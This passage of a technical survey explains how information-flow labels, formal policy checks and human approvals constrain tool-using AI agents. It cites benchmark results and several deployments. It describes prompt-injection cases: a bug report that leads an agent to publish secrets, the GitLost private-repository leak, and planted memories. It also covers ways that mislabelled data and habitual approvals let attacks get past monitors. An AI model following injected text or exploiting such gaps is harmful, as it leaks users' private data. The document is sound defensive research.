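6. Rewrite each requirement as a specification that a monitor can check.

The two rules for the calendar agent come out of these steps as follows:

| Step | User | Other attendees |
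|---|---|---|
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | They learn of a change too late |
| Behaviour | The agent puts private details in an email | The agent moves a meeting without telling them |
| Requirement | Notices contain only essential event details, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | The agent promptly notifies all other attendees of a change |
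| Specification | No email contains data that is private to its recipient | One `send_email` to every attendee directly follows each `update_event` |

The last step changes the meaning slightly. The first requirement limits notices to essential details, but the specification only excludes private ones, so an email to Bob describing every meeting he has had with the user would comply. In the second column, "promptly" becomes "directly" and "all other attendees" becomes "every attendee". If the calendar lists the user as an attendee, the agent has to email her about a change she has just approved. Such differences are easier to spot by reading down a column than by reading a rule with no recorded reason.

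The analysis covers only the losses somebody thinks of and chooses to prevent. Doshi and colleagues also mention that the agent could move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, and neither specification prevents this. Applying the same steps to the first of these hazards might produce a rule that the user must confirm any change to a high-priority event. The monitor would then need to know each event's priority, which many calendars don't record. A hazard analysis can therefore add to what people have to write, although each addition is tied to a harm someone wants to prevent.

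This is one reason Doshi and colleagues recommend agents with a single task. A team can list most of what could go wrong when an agent reschedules meetings, but it is hard even to state what safe behaviour would be for a general-purpose assistant.

### Block, require, allow or confirm

A specification still leaves open how strictly to treat each call. Doshi and colleagues sort the possible treatments into four tiers:

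- **Block:** the monitor refuses the call. Private data may not flow into `send_email`.
- **Require:** the agent must make the call. Each attendee gets an email after an update.
- **Allow:** the call runs without a question to the user. The first notice to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary.
- **Confirm:** the user decides. She has to approve any email that includes private information.

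The "block" and "confirm" examples concern the same email, so the developer also has to decide which tier takes precedence. One workable choice is to block private data by default and let the user's explicit approval lift the block for one message.

The tiers let a developer choose how much freedom the agent has. At the cautious end, Doshi and colleagues suggest blocking every `send_email` after a call to `list_events`. This stops the leak, but it also stops the agent from ever sending the notices that are mandatory under the "require" tier, because the agent has to list events to find a conflict. A monitor that looks ahead, as Agent-C does, would therefore block the agent from moving the meeting at all.

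A more flexible policy hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept some risk could instead allow emails that follow an approved template or pass a keyword filter. A template with a single slot for the new time would have protected the user, because the email could not have included a reason. A keyword filter would have helped only if it listed the right words.

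Another option is to ask for confirmation only when an email goes outside the company. Bob is a colleague, so if this were the only safeguard, the agent would have sent him the email without asking.

### Labels that every MCP tool would have to carry

To enforce the specifications, the monitor needs labels at run time, and MCP's optional hints do not supply them. Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP should require every server to provide at least three:

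- **capability**, such as read-only, write-only, read-write or execute;
- **confidentiality**, which states whether the data is sensitive;
- **trust level**, which states whether someone has verified the output.

Each label is a key and a value, and developers can add their own keys. For example, a server could tag an event's title as "private" under the key `confidentiality`, and as "yes", "no" or "unsure" under the key `is_PII` (personally identifiable information). A policy could then block private data from any tool with the capability `external_write`, and ask the user whenever `is_PII` is "unsure". The "unsure" value is useful because a server limited to "yes" and "no" will sometimes guess.

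The tag "private" alone is too coarse for the calendar agent. The details of Bob's meeting are private to its attendees, including Bob, so a monitor that blocks all private data from leaving would stop the agent from telling him where the meeting is. The specification needs a label that lists the permitted readers, but Doshi and colleagues leave labels for identity and scope to later work.

Mandatory labels can still be wrong. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies limit agents to third-party tools from trusted vendors, or require certification before anyone connects such a tool. They hope software will eventually be able to check some labels against a tool's code, as the app store's checker did for Android apps.

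### What the Alloy model checked

Doshi and colleagues tested their idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in first-order logic. The model contains the tools, the steps of a run and the messages that pass between them, each with labels for confidentiality and integrity. A hazard is a true-or-false condition such as `private_leak`, which is true if private data reaches a tool that is not authorised to receive it. The safeguards are steps, such as a user confirmation, that must come at certain points in the run.

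Alloy's analyser then searches every possible run up to a chosen size for one in which the hazard occurs. It quickly found runs that leaked private data into an outside email when there were no policies, but found none once the policies were added. It also confirmed that the policies still allowed useful runs, including one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without a leak.

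Alloy's search is exhaustive only within its bound. If the analyser checks runs of up to ten steps, it cannot find a leak that takes eleven. A proof by induction, like the one for a monitor that refuses each forbidden call, has no such limit, but it takes the forbidden pattern as given. Alloy helps people check beforehand whether a set of rules together prevents the harm they had in mind.

The answer depends on the model describing the tools accurately and on the labels being correct. For example, if a real calendar service emails attendees whenever an event changes, but the model's `update_event` does not, Alloy will not report leaks through those emails.

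The only evidence so far is this one small model. Doshi and colleagues still plan to build the engine that would intercept real tool calls, study how developers can write and maintain labels efficiently, and test the process on more tools. No measurements yet support the claim that the process reduces human effort.

### Labels from tool descriptions

A language model can read a tool's description and propose labels for it. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at ByteDance that does this with little human involvement. The system turns an agent's trace into a graph of which data and instructions led to which calls, and checks labels along the graph. It also keeps a registry of tools and data. People can write the entries by hand, or software can derive them from tool descriptions before deployment or label new tools and data during a run without human input.

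To label a tool before deployment, AgentArmor works through its description:

1. It lists the parameters and decides whether each one is data or a reference to data, such as a file path.
2. For a reference, it decides whether the tool reads or writes what the path points to.
3. It works out which inputs the returned value depends on.
4. It assesses the tool's risk, partly from who provides it, and assigns levels of integrity and confidentiality.

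The description of `git_clone`, for example, mentions a web address as input. The registry entry must also record that the tool creates a local folder whose contents come from that address, because the trace alone does not show this.

AgentArmor's rules judge a tool by its provider, giving high integrity to whatever an internal, trusted tool returns. A company's own mail reader is such a tool, but outsiders write many of the emails it returns. The provider rule alone would give those emails high integrity, which is dangerous. In AgentArmor's worked example, a separate registry entry prevents this by giving the email data low integrity.

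On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while utility without attacks fell from 73% to 72%. These figures are for the whole system, including a language model that infers which earlier text led to each call, so they don't measure how many of the labels were right. A wrong label may have had no effect on these tasks, or other parts of the system may have made up for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the model's reasoning about dependencies is correct and that attackers could exploit this.

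A more direct measurement comes from Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Their monitor, SEAgent, uses five labels per tool. OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators labelled the same 80 tools independently, and the team compared the results using Cohen's κ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

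| Label | Possible values | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Object the tool acts on | local, external, physical | 1.00 |
| Action | read, write, execute | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity of the operation | low, moderate, high | 0.77 |
| Privacy of the result | general, personal | 0.87 |
| Integrity of the result | trusted, unfiltered | 0.92 |

The overall κ was 0.95. If this figure pools all 400 labels, the model and the people disagreed on about 17 to 20 of them. They disagreed most on sensitivity, which requires judging consequences, and never on whether a tool acts on local files, outside services or physical devices.

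Some disagreements between the model and the annotators make no difference. The model classified switching off two-factor authentication as "write" and the annotators classified it as "execute", but SEAgent's policy against prompt injection treats both alike. Other disagreements can let a risky call through. The annotators gave a tool that opens web pages moderate sensitivity because it could take the user to a phishing site, while the model rated it "low". With the model's label, a policy that covers only moderate and high sensitivity can't stop the tool, and SEAgent allows every call that no policy forbids.

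Because of such cases, Ji and colleagues have people check the model's labels. Where the human and model labels differed on these 80 tools, they used the human label, which was not always the safer choice. For a tool that runs terminal commands, the annotators labelled the output "general" and the model labelled it "personal". A terminal command can print a file of passwords. One of SEAgent's four test policies blocks emails after a highly sensitive tool has returned personal data, but it would not apply with the human label. The policy on untrusted external data would not apply either, because the terminal is local, so an agent could read the passwords and email them to a stranger.

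A second case shows how false alarms can create pressure to relax a correct label. In a test on 214 ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia "trusted" in a real deployment would prevent this. It would, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the paper's own instructions to the labelling model classify everything published through public channels as unfiltered. A reviewer who relaxes labels to remove false alarms can let through the attacks those labels were meant to stop.

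With the corrected labels, SEAgent stopped every attack in AgentDojo and in InjecAgent, the benchmark the 80 tools came from. This doesn't show how many attacks the uncorrected labels would have let through. The comparison also didn't measure whether the model's labels save labour, since the annotators labelled all 80 tools themselves. A reviewer who starts from the model's answer should be faster, but may accept it too readily.

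### Rules from examples

Models can draft rules as well as labels. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes the policy, a solver checks it and an administrator reviews it before deployment.

The drafting model receives the tools' specifications and records of ordinary tasks and successful attacks. It writes three kinds of rule. Task permissions limit the agent to the tools that a request needs. Hard invariants, such as a ban on sending data to an address taken from injected text, apply to every task. Procedural obligations cover doubtful cases, for instance by requiring approval when the agent made up a tool argument.

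The drafting model's instructions allow it to use evidence from an attack to restrict or deny a call, but never to grant a new permission. Otherwise, an attacker whose text appeared in the records might be able to make the model draft a looser policy.

Rules refer to a fixed set of facts about each call, such as whether the tool deletes something or where an argument came from. Each fact has a limited number of possible values, so Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, can search all their combinations. For a safety property A, it looks for facts *r* and a decision *v* that satisfy

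Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v),

where Domain(r) means that the combination of facts is possible and P(r, v) means that the policy gives the decision *v* for those facts. A solution is a situation in which the policy permits something that A forbids. The model then revises its draft, and the cycle repeats until Z3 finds no solution for any of the properties.

This checks the policy completely against the stated properties, but it cannot find a property that nobody stated. If the list has no property about who may read a calendar event, a policy that leaks calendar events will pass. Z3 also takes the facts as given, but during a run a language model supplies some of them, including whether an email address came from the user or from untrusted text. If the model gets one wrong, a sound policy can allow an attack.

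Zhang and colleagues tested policies with and without human review. In the table, DeepSeek-v4-pro is the agent and the tasks come from AgentDyn.

| Policy | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| Drafted by GPT-5.5 in ten rounds, with human review | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| Drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro in five rounds, no review | 53.3% | 42.9% | 0.7% |
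| The same, with half as much training data | 50.0% | 43.2% | 0.7% |
| Drafted by Qwen3.6-Flash or MiniMax-M2.5 in five rounds, no review | 28.3–31.7% | 23.2–27.1% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Drafted for AgentDojo instead | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% |

The 0.7% attack success rate means that two of the 280 attack cases succeeded, compared with 24 when there was no policy. Unreviewed policies let through no more attacks than the reviewed one. Their errors blocked legitimate work instead, and policies drafted by weaker models blocked much more of it. Blocking legitimate work is preferable to letting attacks through, but the two results are connected, because restricting an agent's actions also limits what an attacker can make it do.

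The agent completed four more of the 60 tasks with the reviewed policy than with the best unreviewed one, but the table does not isolate the effect of the review. The reviewed policy also had a stronger drafting model, twice as many rounds and more training data, and the researchers adjusted the prompts as they went. Any of these differences could account for the gain.

Each policy also fitted its own benchmark closely. The one for AgentDyn has 16 rules and the one for AgentDojo has 11, but they share only eight. One of the AgentDyn rules forbids the agent from looking at a bank balance after a payment unless the task calls for it. When the researchers used the AgentDojo policy on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only six of the 60 tasks. With the AgentDyn policy, utility on AgentDojo fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. A company that adds a new set of tools should therefore expect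 to draft and review its policy again.

Even the 60.0% may be optimistic for new tasks. The AgentDyn scores are all multiples of 1/60, so the test evidently covered all 60 user tasks, including the ones the training cases came from.

### Rules from a written policy

Many companies already have their rules in English, so a model only needs to translate them into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 τ-bench's retail policies and asked it to write the rules for Agent-C. They ran the small model Qwen3-8B under these rules on the ordinary retail tasks. Conformance was 100% and utility was 42.1%, the same as with the hand-written rules.

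The conformance figure is weak evidence, since Agent-C reaches 100% on any rules it enforces correctly. The equal utility is better evidence because it suggests that the generated rules did not block legitimate work that the hand-written ones allowed. The model tended to add checks that the rules for other tools already covered, but these did no measurable harm on these tasks.

But ordinary customers rarely expose a rule that is too loose. If the generated rules had omitted the check on who owns an order, a customer asking about her own order would not have revealed the omission. The adversarial retail tasks would have been a harder test. The trial also covers only one policy, one agent model and one set of tasks. Matching the hand-written rules is reassuring only if those rules are right, and their refund condition was too loose.

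### Leaving data unlabelled until it matters

A company with hundreds of tools may want to use an agent before anyone has labelled them all. APPA allows this through gradual annotation. Kravchenko and colleagues adapt the idea from programming languages in which programmers can add type declarations bit by bit.

Data from an unlabelled tool gets the label "unknown". This is not a level somewhere between trusted and untrusted, since any such position would be a guess. Instead, APPA keeps two things for the agent's context: the label L established so far, and a list U of sources whose labels are still missing. When the agent combines data, APPA joins the labels and merges the lists:

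(L, U) ⊔ (L′, U′) = (L ⊔ L′, U ∪ U′).

The agent can keep working with the data until a call depends on the missing label. APPA then runs a cast, a function the developer has registered to find out the label. Suppose Alice connects an unlabelled notes app to her agent, whose context may so far go to Alice, Bob and Carol.

1. The agent reads a note. The established readers stay the same, and APPA adds the note to the list of unresolved sources.
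2. The agent compares the note with Alice's calendar. No check needs the note's label, so nothing happens.
3. The agent proposes an email to Carol. APPA now has to know whether Carol may read the note.
4. A cast looks up whom Alice has shared the note with and returns {Alice, Carol}.
5. APPA takes the intersection with the established readers, which gives {Alice, Carol}, and allows the email.

If the app had no sharing list, or the lookup failed, APPA would refuse the email. The developer also sets a ceiling for each cast, the least restrictive label that the cast may assign. With a ceiling of {Alice, Bob, Carol}, a faulty cast could wrongly allow Bob to see the note, but it could never label the note public.

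Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a cast can never loosen the label already established. They also prove that any call APPA allows under gradual annotation would also be allowed with complete labels, provided every cast returns a label at least as restrictive as the correct one. A developer can check this condition by inspecting and testing the code if the cast reads an access list. If the cast is a model that predicts from the note's text who should see it, whether the condition holds is as uncertain as any other judgement by a model.

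Gradual annotation saves the most work when unlabelled data seldom reaches a sensitive call. It may save little for an agent that reads widely and then sends email. Once the agent reads an unlabelled note, the note stays on the context's list, so APPA has to resolve it when the agent next sends an email, even if the email has nothing to do with the note.

### Does a model that writes labels undo the guarantee?

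A monitor is meant to replace a model's judgement with a fixed check. If a model writes the labels, its mistakes become part of that check, and the proof that the monitor enforces its policy does not correct them.

Having a model set labels in advance is of limited benefit. Repeated attempts cannot change a fixed label, whereas each attempt against a judge model that is wrong 1% of the time gives an attacker another chance. But with a 1% error rate per label, the 100 fields in the earlier example are likely to contain at least one gap, and an attacker who finds it can use it until somebody corrects the label.

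The main advantage of writing labels in advance is that people can check them. A careful person can read all 400 labels for the 80 tools in SEAgent's trial, whereas nobody can list every situation in which a judge model will have to decide. Once someone corrects a label, it also stays corrected. But the terminal and Wikipedia examples show that reviewers make mistakes too. They would probably do better to concentrate on the labels where an error would let harm through, such as "trusted", "low sensitivity" and "general", than to give all 400 equal attention.

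This advantage disappears when a model assigns labels during a run. AgentArmor's run-time labeller and the model that supplies facts to ActGov both read text that an attacker may have written, and nobody reviews their answers before the call. ActGov limits its model to a few possible answers, which prevents it from issuing arbitrary instructions, but an attacker could still cause it to choose "from the user" when the right answer is "from untrusted text".

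Even before deployment, a labelling model may read hostile text if a third party wrote the tool's description. The taxi app that used its description to exclude a competitor could also have asked for a better label there. SEAgent and ActGov avoid this problem by assuming that tools or their specifications come from a trusted source. AgentArmor checks tool descriptions for injected instructions, which again depends on detecting the attack.

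Solvers are good at finding rules that contradict each other or a stated property, so they can take over part of the review. For example, the cautious policy blocks all email after `list_events`, while another rule requires an email for every update. A solver could detect that under these rules the agent can never both list events and move a meeting. It would not detect that the policy fails to protect high-priority meetings, because no formula mentions them. The hazard analysis, in which people decide which losses matter, can supply the missing formula, and the solver can then check whether the drafted rules prevent those losses.

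Safe defaults deal with labels and rules that are missing altogether. The four systems differ in what they do then:

| System | What happens if a label or rule is missing |
|---|---|
| AgentArmor | Data and tool results get low integrity and medium confidentiality |
| SEAgent | A call that matches no policy runs |
| ActGov | A call outside the task's permissions does not run |
| APPA | A call that needs an unresolved label does not run |

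With ActGov's strict default, no attacks succeeded on the unfamiliar benchmark, but agents completed hardly any tasks. SEAgent's default keeps agents useful when the policies have gaps, but it also allows any action that someone forgot to write a policy against.

A default cannot correct a label that is present but wrong. APPA asks for a cast when a note has no label, but it accepts an existing "trusted" label even if that label is wrong. A developer can limit this danger by starting everything with a strict label, letting the model tighten labels on its own, and requiring a person to approve any proposal to loosen one. The model's unreviewed mistakes can then block useful work, but they cannot open a new route for an attacker. People still have to make every decision that lets the agent do more, and there may be many of these in a mailbox or a calendar.

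## What enforcement costs in use: blocked tasks, approvals and deployment

A monitor that works as intended will still block some calls that a task needs. The application can then refuse the call, ask a person to approve it, or let the agent look for another way to do the task.

### Refuse, replan or ask

Refusing keeps the guarantee without involving a person, but may leave the task unfinished. Replanning also keeps the guarantee, but it takes extra model calls and works only if a permitted route exists. Once Alice's agent has read the newsletter, for example, no new plan can make its context trusted again. Asking a person can allow the task to continue at any point, but the person's judgement then replaces the monitor's check for that call.

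Many agents already ask a person to approve some tool calls. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools by itself and asks before using others. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that most studies overstate the cost of enforcement because they compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected agent whose calls all go through without approval. If a company would otherwise have a person approve each consequential call, label checks save some of those approvals, and completion rates don't show that benefit.

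### Counting the requests

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. Human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the number of calls, over all completed tasks, that fail the policy check and so need a person's approval. TCR@k, the task completion rate at *k*, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* such calls. If v(τ) is the number of failing calls in a trace τ, and there are *n* tasks, then

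HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks, and

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

Suppose Alice gives her agent four tasks:

| Task | Completed | Calls that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find the room for a meeting | Yes | 0 |
| Tell Carol that Alice is late | Yes | 1 |
| Work through a short to-do list | Yes | 4 |
| Book a trip | No | 6 |

The HITL load is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@4 is 75%. Allowing more than four approvals doesn't raise the TCR further, because the agent never books the trip.

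The load excludes the six requests from the failed task, on the assumption that a person would have stopped the agent. But in most failed runs in the team's experiments, the agent kept repeating calls the policy didn't allow, so real users would see more requests than the load includes. The load also falls when an agent completes fewer tasks, so it can't be interpreted well without the completion rate.

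### A planner that knows the rules

The planner in FIDES learns about a policy only when a call fails. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES, with the same checks but a better-informed planner:

- Each tool's description states whether its calls are consequential, send data out or are always allowed. The planner also knows the label of its own context.
- Before it opens a hidden variable, the planner has to call a `plan` tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
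- When it opens the variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents, which keeps the context trusted. It can also open the variable without asking and accept an untrusted context.

Suppose a harmless email from outside contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. If the planner opens the email without asking the user to endorse it, the user has to approve all ten calls, whereas endorsing the email takes only one request. When no consequential call follows, asking for endorsement adds an unnecessary request. In one test task, the agent had to summarise three appointments and find a password-reset link. It planned no consequential calls, so it opened the data and finished without asking the user to endorse or approve anything.

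Endorsement also makes each answer riskier, because one "yes" covers everything in the email, including an instruction that the user has overlooked. Separate approvals would at least show the user each action. Kolluri and colleagues did not add an equivalent request for releasing confidential data. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user still approves each such call.

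The team tested four agents on AgentDojo without attacks. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential call, and the other three ask only when a call fails the policy check.

| Model and agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with none (TCR@0) | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, basic with label checks | 72.2% | 38.4% | 39.4 |
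| GPT-4o, FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5, basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, basic with label checks | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Label checks alone reduced the approval load by about a fifth with GPT-5 and a third with GPT-4o, without reducing the number of completed tasks. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed as many tasks without any approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. This suggests that much of the utility lost in earlier tests came from planners running into blocks they could have avoided.

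The extra information did not help GPT-4o. With that model, PRUDENTIA completed fewer tasks unaided than FIDES and needed three times as many approvals, so PRUDENTIA depends on a model that can plan around labels.

These results don't show how well the systems resist attacks, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject every call caused by an injection. They tested attacks separately, using WASP, a benchmark for browser agents with copies of GitLab and Reddit. In each of its 84 cases, the user asks for a comment or an upvote, and an attacker has planted text on the page. Depending on the model, the text diverted the basic agent in 15–29% of the GitLab cases and 36–61% of the Reddit cases. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But neither task requires the planner to read the planted text, so the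 text can stay hidden from it throughout. The team reports that FIDES does about as well.

PRUDENTIA needs more model calls than FIDES or the basic agent with label checks. On banking tasks with o4-mini, it averaged 7.9 turns, compared with 3.4 for FIDES and 2.6 for the basic agent. With GPT-4o, a banking task cost 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for the basic agent. The money hardly matters at this scale, but the extra turns make users wait, as Agent-C's checks also do.

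### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than permission requests, though people also reject a plan because they prefer a different one.

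In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, the judge model that can replace these requests, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because auto mode is its product. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but even allowing for that, their review was far from careful.

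Other studies have had similar results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that only 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who review agent-written code for open-source projects. Between each reviewer's early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period. The team thinks habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust alone.

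Some users supervise the agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Other users switch off permission checks entirely. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began this way.

### What a careless "yes" does to the guarantee

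If a person can override the monitor, the guarantee is only that a forbidden call never runs without someone's approval.

Suppose a person recognises a harmful request with probability *q*, and an attacker gets the agent to make *m* such requests. If the person judges each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − qᵐ.

At the testers' early detection rate of 17%, a single request gets through 83% of the time, and at least one of two gets through 97%. At the later rate of 5%, a single request gets through 95% of the time.

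A label that is too strict can reduce safety if the monitor requests human approval instead of refusing the call. A needless refusal only blocks work, but people who answer many needless requests become less likely to notice a dangerous one. The results for *Flowsh* with approvals and for PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo don't include this effect, because both evaluations assume an approver who makes no mistakes.

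PRUDENTIA's lower load should therefore improve security as well as convenience. But fewer requests may not be enough, because the testers missed five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. A label system could also improve the requests by telling the user where the data came from and who would newly receive it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work, so nobody knows how much they would raise *q*.

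A developer can remove the user's option to approve the worst actions. Claude Code's auto mode has a category of hard denials, which includes sending secrets to outside services. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

FIDES has been available since version 1.3.0 of Agent Framework, Microsoft's software library for building agents. Microsoft announced this in May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Its documentation describes FIDES as experimental and available only in Python. FIDES has no effect until a developer adds it to an agent.

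The developer then has to label tools that return data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public, private or user identity), and set limits on tools that act on data. For example, the developer can block a file-writing tool in untrusted contexts and a public-comment tool in any context that contains private data. The framework joins the labels and performs the checks.

Microsoft's documentation lists output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public by default, but its announcement gave the default as trusted and public. Microsoft also used the announcement to ask developers whether a stricter default would be better. Developers can avoid relying on either version by setting the defaults themselves.

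The documented default protects against injection but not against leaks. If the developer of the calendar agent forgot to label `list_events`, the medical appointment would count as public, and a confidentiality limit on `send_email` would let the agent tell Bob about it. Correctly labelling the data as private would stop that, but it would also block the harmless notice, because developers cannot use the three levels to specify permitted readers.

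When a call breaks a policy, the framework blocks it by default. It can instead ask for approval, or only record what it would have blocked. Developers can use the record-only setting to find labels that are too strict before any user sees an approval request.

In Microsoft's main example, an attacker posts a bug report with hidden instructions, and the agent reads a file of secrets and tries to publish it in a comment. The framework blocks the call and asks the user to approve it, showing the tool's name and the label that caused the block. If the user approves out of habit, the secrets become public.

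Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes with finer labels. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, can track labels through an experimental feature that the user must switch on, but the feature does not yet cover every tool. An open-source gateway adds labels to MCP servers that lack them. For each tool, somebody has to specify the format of the results, write a Python function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. One policy looks up a chat channel's members and asks the user only if a member would gain access to new data. Because these labels can list readers, they could express the calendar rule.

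### GitHub's filter, and what it leaves out

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents that do routine work on code repositories, such as sorting bug reports. It removes text from insufficiently trusted authors before the agent reads it, according to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. Because the removed text never enters the agent's context, the system doesn't need to restrict later calls because of it.

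Trust depends on the author's role in the project and on whether a maintainer has accepted the contribution. GitHub's documentation lists four levels that a maintainer can require:

- **merged:** changes that are already part of the main code;
- **approved:** text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories;
- **unapproved:** text by other contributors;
- **none:** text by anyone who is not blocked.

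Public repositories default to "approved". Private repositories have no filter unless somebody sets one. A maintainer can also endorse a single bug report by attaching a chosen tag to it.

This takes very little work, because GitHub already records who wrote each item and what role they have. The filter is least useful when the task requires reading text from strangers. An agent that sorts public bug reports cannot see most of them under the default setting, so maintainers have to lower the requirement for the agents most exposed to attack.

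GitHub's system records which data is confidential but does not yet use these records to block anything. In July 2026, researchers at Noma Security demonstrated that an attacker could extract private code by posting one crafted report in a public repository, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) adds that the workflow in the demonstration was misconfigured. A confidentiality check on public posts could have stopped the leak even after the prompt injection had worked.

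For call history, the main product is Amazon's, with its 24-hour limit on how far back a rule can look.

Microsoft's and GitHub's documents contain no figures on how many agents use these labels, how often the checks stop legitimate work, or how often users override them. Some of these figures could be calculated from the logs that both systems keep. The closest thing to a public test of Microsoft's version is the comparison by Kravchenko and colleagues, who built their two FIDES agents with Agent Framework. But they wrote the policies themselves, so the results don't show how well ordinary users configure the system.

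### Narrow agents or general assistants

Doshi and colleagues recommend single-task agents because their safety requirements are easier to state. The team accepts less autonomy in return for a guarantee, and considers such agents valuable enough for companies to use them to automate jobs such as rescheduling meetings.

Others want guarantees for general assistants. One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that answers all of Alex's unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has sent a question. Once the agent has read both emails, its output has the label

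{Alex, Priya} ⊔ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it cannot reply to Marco without approval. Nobody had to foresee this situation or write a rule about sales figures. *Flowsh* and *Tether* apply similar rules to whatever a programming agent does in a shell, and APPA lets an agent start work before all its tools have labels.

The two sides are partly discussing different guarantees. A developer can state once, for every task, that nobody may receive data they are not allowed to read. Rules about procedures, such as notifying attendees of a change, depend on the agent's purpose, so somebody has to write them for each agent.

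General assistants also need more approvals for the guarantee they can have. Alex's agent needs approval for its reply to Marco even if the reply contains nothing about sales. As it works through the inbox, it will soon need approval for nearly every reply. *Flowsh* reports the same problem in runs that mixed untrusted and confidential data. A developer can reduce the problem by processing each email in a separate branch with its own label, which in effect builds a general assistant out of narrow ones.

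TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security firm Forcepoint on agents with permanent memory, which can store hidden web text as a fact and trust it weeks later in an unrelated task. Microsoft's Agent Framework computes its context label from what the model has read in the current run, so a stored note needs to keep its original label, as in *SPA*. If the label is missing, the framework's default determines whether the planted fact is treated as trusted or untrusted.

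### Do stronger models make enforcement unnecessary?

Kravchenko and colleagues report that all of AgentDojo's stock attacks now fail against leading models without any defence. If new models never followed injected instructions, labels would add too little protection against attackers to justify the work of labelling.

Results for newer attacks are less reassuring. In July 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each in a study Anthropic commissioned. With no permission checks, the attacks succeeded in 19.0% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. With each company's automatic reviewer on, the rates were 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for three Claude models.

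A rate of 0.09% is very low, but an attacker can send many emails. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate could also be higher for an attacker who studies the target. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not any of the models in the results. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to their target defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time, and twelve other defences with similar ease.

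More recently, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode by inserting harmful actions into recorded coding runs. The judge's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks used in this test, which suggests that the improvement was general, but a determined attacker could still find gaps.

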